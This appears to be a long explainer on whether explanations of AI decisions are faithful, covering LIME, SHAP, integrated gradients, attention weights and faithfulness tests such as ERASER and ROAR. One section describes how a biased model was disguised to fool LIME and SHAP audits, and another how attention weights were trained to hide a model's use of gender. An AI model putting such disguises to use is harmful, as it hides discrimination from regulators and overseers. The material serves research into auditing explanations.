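# Faithfulness and usefulness of explanations for AI decisions

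## What is a faithful explanation?

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a model gave a particular output. It can use words, scores or examples. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has adjusted on large amounts of data. Its output may be a label such as "high risk", a paragraph of text or a move in a game. Some models, such as decision trees, are easy to follow because every branching point is a rule that a person can read. Large neural networks have billions of weights, and reading them does not show why the model labelled one patient "high risk" and not another.

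An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, and researchers still disagree about how to find out.

### Where explanations come from

Some explanations come from a post-hoc method, a procedure applied to a finished model from outside. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) surveys more than 110 explanation methods for language software and separates those that need only a model's inputs and outputs from those that also need its internal states. Post-hoc methods often produce a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Readers usually see it as a text with some words highlighted.

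Language models can also explain their own answers. If the model writes out reasoning before it answers, that text is a chain of thought. If it answers and a user then asks why, the reply is a self-explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) expresses the two orders as formulas, where p(a | b) means the probability of a given b. In the predict-then-explain order, the answer *y* depends on the input *x* alone, p(*y* | *x*), and the explanation *z* depends on both, p(*z* | *x*, *y*). In the explain-then-predict order, the explanation depends on the input, p(*z* | *x*), and the answer depends on both, p(*y* | *x*, *z*). An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it and is at best an accurate report of what did. A chain of thought could influence the answer, though the model may have been going to give that answer anyway.

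### Five properties of an explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, illustrate the problem with two patients assessed for heart disease whose descriptions differ only in age. Suppose the model judges that a 65-year-old man with chest pain, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure has heart disease, and gives the chest pain as its reason. Someone then changes only his age, to 45, and the answer becomes "no heart disease". The altered description is a counterfactual, a changed version of an input that shows whether the output changes with it. Here it shows that the answer depended on age, so a faithful explanation should mention age.

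The chest-pain explanation is nonetheless plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that an explanation can have one property without the other. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If readers were instead asked which features they would use themselves, and their answer was presented as the model's reasons, they would find it entirely convincing even though it had nothing to do with the model.

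*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that language models' explanations tend to be more convincing than faithful because developers train the models on an enormous range of human writing and then on human feedback about their answers. Both stages teach a model what a good reason sounds like, without comparing the reason with the computation behind the answer.

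An explanation can also be faithful and wrong about the world. Suppose the model had written "he is 65, and I disregarded the pain", and this was true. A cardiologist would object to the medical reasoning, but the explanation would show a developer a fault to repair. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a wrong prediction can come with a faithful account of the reasoning that led to it. A strange-looking explanation is therefore hard to interpret, because the fault may lie in the model or in the explanation. Lyu and colleagues imagine a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and an explanation according to which it relies mostly on words like "the" and "a". The model may really rely on them because of some accident of its training data, or it may rely on "awesome" and "great", as it should, and the explanation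 is false.

An explanation can also be incomplete, meaning that its statements are true but it leaves out something that influenced the output. The explanation in the chest-pain case may be of this kind. If deleting the chest pain from the older man's description also changes the answer, then the pain did matter and the model only left out age. If deleting it changes nothing, the stated reason is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) stress this distinction in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* and object to experiments that plant a hint in a question and count any explanation that doesn't mention it as unfaithful. They argue that a language model's computation runs through many components at once, while prose comes one word after another, so any verbal account has to compress and select. That seems right, but omissions can still be harmful. An explanation that leaves out age doesn't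 tell a patient who suspects the system marked him down for his age what he needs to know.

An explanation is useful if it helps someone predict, check, correct or challenge the system. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinician who asks a model what would have to be different for a high-risk patient to count as low risk. The model replies that a systolic blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would have been enough. A doctor and patient could act on that answer if it is true of the model, but in the paper's experiments such answers were often false when the models had to name the smallest sufficient change.

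An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues, however, hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions concern different uses. The highlights help a person decide whether to accept an answer, but they would be useless or even harmful to someone who wanted to repair the model or who changed a treatment because of the stated reason.

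### Why Jacovi and Goldberg judge faithfulness on its own

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote their paper because researchers kept confusing these properties, above all faithfulness and plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will offend again, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because it raises the judge's confidence while hiding the model's real reasons. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and others produced a misleading explanation using attention weights, internal numbers that people often read as a sign of which words a model relies on. They trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions. The model would have seemed free of bias to a user who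 looked at the attention weights.

From this Jacovi and Goldberg derive some rules for anyone testing faithfulness:

- People should not rate the explanations. A person who could recognise a faithful one would already understand the model and would not need it.
- The correct answers to the task should not serve as a yardstick either, since a method ought to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes.
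- Better decisions by users do not count as evidence, for the reason that the highlighted punctuation makes plain.
- Models that their designers call "inherently interpretable" have to pass the same tests as any other.

They also think the field is wrong to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation simplifies the computation, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which the two differ. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which kinds of input.

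### Three assumptions behind the tests

Nobody can directly observe a model's "reasoning process" and compare it with an explanation, so every test of faithfulness relies on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the existing tests, which they describe without endorsing.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It allows a tester to reject any method that gives different explanations for two models that always agree. Lyu and colleagues reply that different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list through quite different steps. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress the further problem that a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs. Even the switch between the two heart patients might therefore be due to chance.

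The *prediction assumption* is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method fails if it gives very different explanations for two nearly identical cases with the same outcome. But inputs that look similar to a person may not be similar for a language model, since removing a comma can change its output.

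The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It underlies the popular test of erasing the words an explanation scores highest to see whether the answer changes. In practice, parts of an input often work together. For example, age might matter only in patients with chest pain. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point to language models that still label a text positive or negative after every word expressing a feeling has been removed, apparently using what they learned in training.

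Tests that lean on different assumptions can therefore give different verdicts on the same explanation.

### MYCIN, and people's reports about themselves

Earlier AI programs did not have this problem, or had it in a milder form. In the 1970s, researchers built MYCIN to advise physicians on infections, and stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules. The English version of Rule 009 is roughly that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. Scott, Clancey and colleagues write in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that explaining such a system can amount to printing the rule. MYCIN also recorded every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, with the reason for each failure. When MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer, and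 WHY again to see the larger goal. Typing HOW showed where a fact had come from, which was sometimes the physician's own earlier answer.

These printouts were more or less faithful by construction, but they were still disappointing. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight but leaves out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN didn't need that fact to apply the rule, so a faithful trace could not include it. If a student wanted to know why the program had asked one question before another, the true answer was often that it tried its rules in the order people had happened to enter them. Clancey also noticed that physicians very often could not justify rules that they themselves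 believed and followed.

Psychologists had by then collected more systematic evidence of that sort. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Some pairs were meant to prompt a particular answer, as "ocean-moon" was for "Tide". On average across eight such cues, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answer from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the pairs well, but explained their answers with remarks like "My mother uses Tide".

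Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked for their reasons, they judge what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that instead of introspecting. Their answers are therefore right when the real cause is obvious. The chest-pain explanation seems very similar, since it gives a plausible cause instead of the actual one.

The scope of their conclusion is disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) presents the philosophical objection that position was a cause of the shoppers' decision process but not part of it, so the shoppers' failure to notice it does not show that introspection about deciding is untrustworthy. This objection may defend introspection, but it does little to help anyone who wants an explanation, since they are asking for the cause.

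The newer experiments are a more serious challenge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two rental homes, or two films, that varied on nine attributes, and then state how much weight they had given each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the weights that best fitted their choices, at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned money for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the person did. If people were only guessing at plausible causes, the observers should have done about as well. However, tenants expect to care about size, kitchen quality and traffic, whereas the shoppers in 1977 had no reason to think that the position of a stocking could matter.

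## How do methods that score input features explain a decision?

Feature attribution methods score input features by running the model on altered inputs or by calculating how its output responds to small changes in the input. The scores therefore do not depend on anyone's account of their own reasons. The features can be words, a patient's age, a patch of an image or part of a game-playing program's screen.

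The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. Their scores look alike but measure different things, and people often draw conclusions that the scores do not support.

### LIME fits a simple model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one particular input. Suppose a model has sorted an internet post under "atheism" rather than "Christianity". LIME then takes these steps:

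1. It makes many copies of the post and deletes a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear model to these records, in which the presence of a word adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

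Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the original model's output for the altered copy z, and z′ is a row of ones and zeros that marks which words remain. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The penalty Ω(g) rules out explanations with more than a chosen number of words. Each word's score is the amount g assigns to it.

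Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that correctly classified 94% of the posts held out from training. The highest-scoring words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy had hidden.

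"Why Should I Trust You?", which introduced LIME, also warns of two limits. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, no linear model will fit it well, though LIME can measure how bad the fit is. The chosen features may also be unable to express the real reason for a decision. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, so deleting patches of it doesn't explain the label.

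### SHAP divides the output among the features

LIME sets its weights by a rule of thumb. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaced this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In the paper's method, SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output.

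Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time. Each changes the expected output by some amount, which may depend on what the model already has. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. The value v(S) is the expected output when the model has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

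Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive feature scores with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. A missing feature scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, that feature's score does not fall.

Calculating v(S) is difficult because most models cannot run with a feature missing. In principle, SHAP averages over the values that the missing features tend to have given the known ones. In practice, it usually fills the gaps with values from other cases as if the features were independent, which can produce unrealistic combinations such as a retired six-year-old. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. The first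 version can also give a score to a feature the model doesn't use. For example, grey hair can receive a score from a model that uses only age, because knowing about the hair changes the expected age.

With M features, the sum also has to cover 2ᴹ sets, which is more than a million when M is 20. Lundberg and Lee therefore showed how to compute Shapley values using a regression like LIME's but with different weights. Their method, Kernel SHAP, estimates the scores from a sample of the sets.

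### Two models with the same scores

Suppose one bank's program approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor (A) or collateral (B), and another bank's program requires both. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. "Missing" means the applicant does not have the item.

| What the applicant has | Either is enough | Both required |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Guarantor only | 1 | 0 |
| Collateral only | 1 | 0 |
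| Both | 1 | 1 |

An applicant has both a guarantor and collateral, and both banks approve. With two features, there are two orders to average over. At the bank where either is enough, the guarantor raises the output from 0 to 1 when it comes first and adds nothing when it comes second, so its score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. At the bank that requires both, the guarantor adds nothing when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. By the same calculation, collateral also scores 0.5 at each bank.

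If the guarantor withdraws, the applicant keeps the loan at the bank where either is enough and loses it at the other. The applicant could not have predicted this from the scores. The scores correctly divide credit for the approval, but the applicant wanted to know what would happen if one thing changed.

Removing one feature at a time does answer that, giving each feature a score of 0 at the bank where either is enough and 1 at the bank where both are required. But a reader who saw the two zeros might wrongly conclude that neither item mattered, when the bank would reject the application if both were missing. The banks differ in how the items work together, which a list with one score per feature cannot show.

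Even the score of 0.5 depends on comparing the applicant with someone who has neither item. Suppose we instead compare the applicant with a population in which half the people have a guarantor and, independently, half have collateral. The average output is then 0.75 for the program that accepts either item and 0.25 for the one that requires both. Each item now scores 0.125 in the first program and 0.375 in the second, although the applicant and the programs haven't changed. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method involves such choices, and that anyone who publishes scores should also report the choices behind them.

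### Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a path

Someone with access to the inside of a neural network can calculate its gradient, which is how steeply the output rises or falls as each input number changes slightly. Gradients take little compute, but they can miss a cause whose effect has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0.

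Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It adds up the gradients on the way and multiplies the total by the distance that each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, programs approximate the integral by summing 20 to 300 gradients.

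Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores for the same input. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. The first number is always the smaller along that line, so it receives the whole score of 1. The Shapley value gives each number a half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this example, call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

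The method does not distinguish the two banks either. Smooth versions of their rules are A + B − AB, where either item is enough, and AB, where both are required. When A and B both equal α as they rise from 0 to 1, the slope for A is 1 − α under the first formula and α under the second, and both average 0.5. The plain gradient at the end of the path does distinguish them, because it is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

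Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight-line path, arguing that only it treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four other sets of principles that do single out the method. Such proofs guarantee that the scores have certain properties, but not that those properties help a user.

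### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for many purposes, methods that score input features do not explain a decision. Their theorem covers any method that is *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if every feature gets the score it would get on its own whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature.

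The user in the theorem sees the scores for one input and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves nearby. The probability of a loan might rise with income, for instance, or fall. Bilodeau and colleagues measure the user's worst-case chance of being right when the first description is true (specificity) and when the second is true (sensitivity). They prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

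Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 on both, which is already the best trade-off this allows.

The theorem requires the feature to take a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few, and the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include models that behave as described near the input and consist of connected straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

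The proof is easiest to see with one feature, where completeness fixes the score as the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. Near x, the output curve can have any shape, rising or falling. Bending the curve up or down far from x changes the average, so the score can take any value. A rising curve and a falling curve can therefore have the same score, and a user who sees only the score cannot tell whether the output rises or falls near x. By linearity, the same construction works with more features for a model that depends on only one of them.

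A positive score therefore does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to recourse, where an applicant needs to know which way to change a feature to get a better result, and to detecting spurious features, such as whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

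To test whether this problem arises outside the worst case, with the curves that ordinary training produces, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They compared the conclusions a user would draw from the scores with what happened when they changed the features directly. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets.

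Their remedy is to put the question to the model directly, by running it on many inputs that differ in the feature of interest. If the output changes, the model is sensitive to that feature. The chance of catching a real dependence with n random queries is

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the range over which the feature varies and L is the steepest slope the model can have. For a 1% change in output, a 5% range and a slope of at most 1, five queries catch a dependence on a single feature about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number grows exponentially with the number of features tested together, and ten watermark pixels need roughly 20,000 queries. That is expensive, but the user gets an answer to the question they had.

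The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what we can infer from the scores about a model's behaviour, but there are exceptions. For linear models, all these methods recover the behaviour exactly, and gradients remain reliable for sufficiently small changes. The proof does not cover LIME, whose scores need not add up to the output difference, although LIME can still fail in practice. The theorem also doesn't show that SHAP scores are false as a division of credit. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both of the theorem's demands, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable demands at once.

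*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them by importance can be both faithful to the individual model and stable across retraining. In 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining with a different random starting point changed which feature SHAP ranked first. Each ranking may still be right about its own model, but the instability matters to someone who treats the ranking as a fact about the world, or who receives a new explanation after a routine update.

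### A biased model that passed inspection

A model's owner can also manipulate these explanations deliberately. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, considered a company that wants to hide a discriminatory model from a regulator. They noticed that the altered inputs LIME and SHAP generate look unlike real people, so a program can learn to recognise them. Their disguised system uses the biased model for inputs that look real and an unbiased model for those that look artificial.

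They tested this on data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 communities and their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased models judged defendants and communities only by race, and loan applicants only by gender. With the disguise, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every defendant and community in the test data and for 91% of the loan applicants. For one defendant, the score for race went from −0.42 to 0, and an irrelevant feature received a score of magnitude 0.42 instead.

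SHAP was harder to fool. The simplest disguise removed the sensitive feature from first place in SHAP's rankings for 84% of defendants, all communities and 85% of loan applicants, but the disguised models agreed with the biased originals on only 75% to 91% of real cases. The trick needs a reasonably accurate detector of artificial inputs, and Slack and colleagues did not test it on gradient methods. An auditor who compared decisions about real black and white defendants would still have found the bias, because the model kept discriminating in real cases.

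### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights set the proportions in which a model combines its internal representations of the positions in a text. Researchers often presented these weights as a ready-made explanation, but Pruthi and others manipulated them to hide a model's use of gender.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention shows which words mattered in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and were common at the time. They argued that if it did, it should agree with other measures of importance. They compared rankings on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For film reviews, the average agreement was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of deleting each word. For posts about hockey and baseball, it was close to 0.1 on both measures. Agreement was much higher in a simpler model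 that processed each word separately. This suggests that attention disagrees with the other measures because a recurrent network's internal state at one word already carries information from others, so the attention weight at that position doesn't measure the importance of that word alone.

They then changed the attention weights without changing the rest of the model. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for and found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative review, the model's attention was on "waste", but weights that favoured "was" gave the same result. Predictions of diabetes from hospital notes were an exception, because a few words identified the positive cases and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

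Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but rejected the argument from altered weights. A model computes its attention weights with parts that were trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had substituted new weights separately for each text without showing that any real model would produce them. Also, a second explanation can exist without making the first one false. On two of the news datasets, a model that weighted all words equally did almost as well as one with trained attention, so these datasets could not show whether attention explains a model's decisions.

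Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models that made the same predictions with different attention weights, though the weights differed less than in the earlier experiment. To compare these weights with the original ones, they gave each set to a simple model that looks at words in isolation. On the diabetes task, the simple model scored 0.75 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with equal weights. The original weights were also better for film reviews, but not for distinguishing types of anaemia.

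This shows that trained attention carries information about which words matter for the task. It is weaker evidence that the original model relied on those words, which is what faithfulness requires. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that their results should caution anyone who looks to attention for one true explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why researchers should use attention to find out which inputs mattered when other methods exist for that purpose.

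### Attribution for large language models, and its cost

Part of the answer today is price. A large language model may have thousands of words in its input, and its output is a text instead of a single label. Researchers usually hold the response fixed and measure how its probability changes when part of the input disappears. *AttriBoT* (2024) gives the simplest version, in which the score of a source sᵢ is

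log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

R is the response, Q the question and C the collection of sources. The method takes one run of the model for each source, plus one more. It also has the weakness seen in the lenient bank example. If two documents contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, so both can score zero.

Exact Shapley values avoid that, but they are practical to compute only when the input is divided into a few large pieces. *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses them to explain a language model's risk ratings of company reports. An average report has five risk headings, so the calculation needs 2⁵ = 32 ratings. Treating each sentence as a feature would require far too many ratings.

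*Tokengeist* (2026) timed several approximations on a model with seven billion weights. ContextCite, which runs the model 64 times with different parts of the input removed, took 9.5 seconds for each passage it explained on one dataset and 25.5 on another. Methods that use attention weights took about 0.2 seconds. The fastest method took 0.05 seconds or less because it only measures how similar two texts are. It never runs the model under study, so it cannot show how that model used the texts.

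Using attention weights instead of removing parts of the input saves more computation when a model writes long reasoning about images. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) calculates that removing each of 50 image regions in turn takes 50 runs of the model, while the run that produces the answer also produces the attention weights. But a typical model of this kind has 28 layers with 28 sets of attention weights each, so anyone using them has to decide how to combine 784 sets, a problem that barely arose in the single-layer networks of 2019.

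*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is another recent method that improves on gradients. It takes the change in each word's internal representation when a blank replaces the word, and multiplies that change by a slope carried back through the model. The product resembles the one in integrated gradients, and its sign shows whether the word supported or opposed the response. Memory use grows only in proportion to the length of the text. When the experimenters hid a relevant passage in a long text, DeltaTrace recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of it than an earlier method, FlashTrace.

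Reasoning models complicate scoring because a sentence in the question may affect the answer only through a step that the model writes in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the scores of successive steps to trace influence on the answer back to the question. This method beat direct scoring in all 40 comparisons in one set of tests, by 11% on average. The tests deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the answer's probability fell, but researchers dispute this measure.

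Some methods also score combinations of features, to capture joint effects that individual scores miss. *SPEX* (2025) does this, and in one text of 128 sentences it identified the three that people had marked as jointly relevant. It can handle about a thousand features but needs tens of thousands of runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) needs a tenth as many runs because it assumes that when a group of features matters together, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Its explanations reproduced the model's outputs about 20% better than single scores did. At the speed of the ContextCite runs in *Tokengeist*, 2,000 runs would still take about five minutes for each answer.

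## Why do tests of faithfulness disagree?

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients can give different scores for the same decision, so researchers need a way to tell which scores are more faithful. They usually change the input or the model and check whether the result fits the explanation. But an explanation that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another.

### Deleting the highlighted words

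DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave two of the most popular tests their usual form. Let f(x) be the probability that a model assigns to its original answer when it sees the text x, and let R be the words that an explanation highlights. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence fell when the tester removed the highlighted words. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when low, because the model's confidence then stayed high when it was given only those words. If an explanation scores every word, the tester treats the highest-scoring ones as highlighted.

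Suppose a model judges the film review "Superb and never dull" to be positive. Explanation A highlights "superb" and explanation B highlights "never".

| What the model sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The full review | 0.9 |
| "superb" alone | 0.7 |
| "never" alone | 0.2 |
| The review without "superb" | 0.8 |
| The review without "never" | 0.7 |

A does better on sufficiency, with a loss of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 against 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for B. B does better on comprehensiveness, with a drop of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 against 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for A. The tests disagree without any measurement error because the two words contribute differently. "Superb" is strong evidence by itself, but "never dull" is similar evidence, so removing "superb" changes little. "Never" means little by itself, but removing it turns "never dull" into "dull". A is therefore the better answer to which word would have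 been enough by itself, and B to which word's removal would lower the score most.

Similar reversals occur with real models. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The words with the highest attention weights scored slightly better than words chosen at random on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081), but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). They call the best way to measure faithfulness "an open question".

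### Predicting the size of the change

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, set a more demanding test, in which the scores have to predict how much the output will change. If φ is the list of scores and I is a change to the input, then

infidelity = average over I of [ I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

I·φ multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds up the results to give the predicted change in output. The formula then subtracts the actual change and squares the difference, so a low value is good.

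The result depends on which changes the tester tries. For example, suppose an applicant has both a guarantor and collateral, and the bank approves anyone with either. The Shapley value gives each item a score of 0.5, while removing one item at a time gives each a score of 0. If the tester also removes one item at a time, the applicant always keeps the loan. The zeros predict this and have an infidelity of 0, whereas the Shapley scores wrongly predict a fall of 0.5 and have an infidelity of 0.25. If the tester removes both items together, the output falls from 1 to 0, so the Shapley scores have an infidelity of 0 and the zeros have an infidelity of 1.

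Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. Plain gradients are the best explanation if the test makes tiny changes to the input, one-at-a-time removal is best if it removes single features, and Shapley values are best if it removes random groups of features with a certain weighting. If the test only replaces the whole input with a baseline, any scores that add up to the total difference in output are perfect. Sarpong and Commey point out that some evaluations use this sum as a test of faithfulness, which methods such as integrated gradients pass trivially because they are designed to.

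Another measure in the same paper, sensitivity, is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A method that gave every input the same explanation would get a perfect score. Lyu and colleagues therefore advise against using stability to measure faithfulness, though they think it may help readers.

### Removing pixels and retraining the model

Deleting part of an input can also produce something unlike anything the model saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect with an image classifier that correctly labelled 76.68% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new model trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The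 remaining pixels therefore still held most of the necessary information, and the original model had failed mainly because the altered pictures were unlike its training data. An ordinary deletion test would have treated the whole loss as a measure of how important the missing pixels were.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image.
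2. The tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average colour.
3. The tester trains a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. The larger the new model's loss of accuracy on the altered test images, the better the method.

One experiment used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. When the top-ranked features were removed without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

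On three collections of photographs, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. The same was true of guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

ROAR also has a serious problem, however. Lyu and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the model that needed explaining. ROAR measures how well a new model can learn the correct labels from what is left, but the old model may have used something else. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that this matters with a two-pixel image whose first pixel always gives the correct label. Suppose a model relies on the second pixel and an explanation correctly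 identifies it. Removing that pixel doesn't make the new model less accurate, so the explanation fails the test, while a rule that always names the first pixel, whatever the model does, gets a perfect result.

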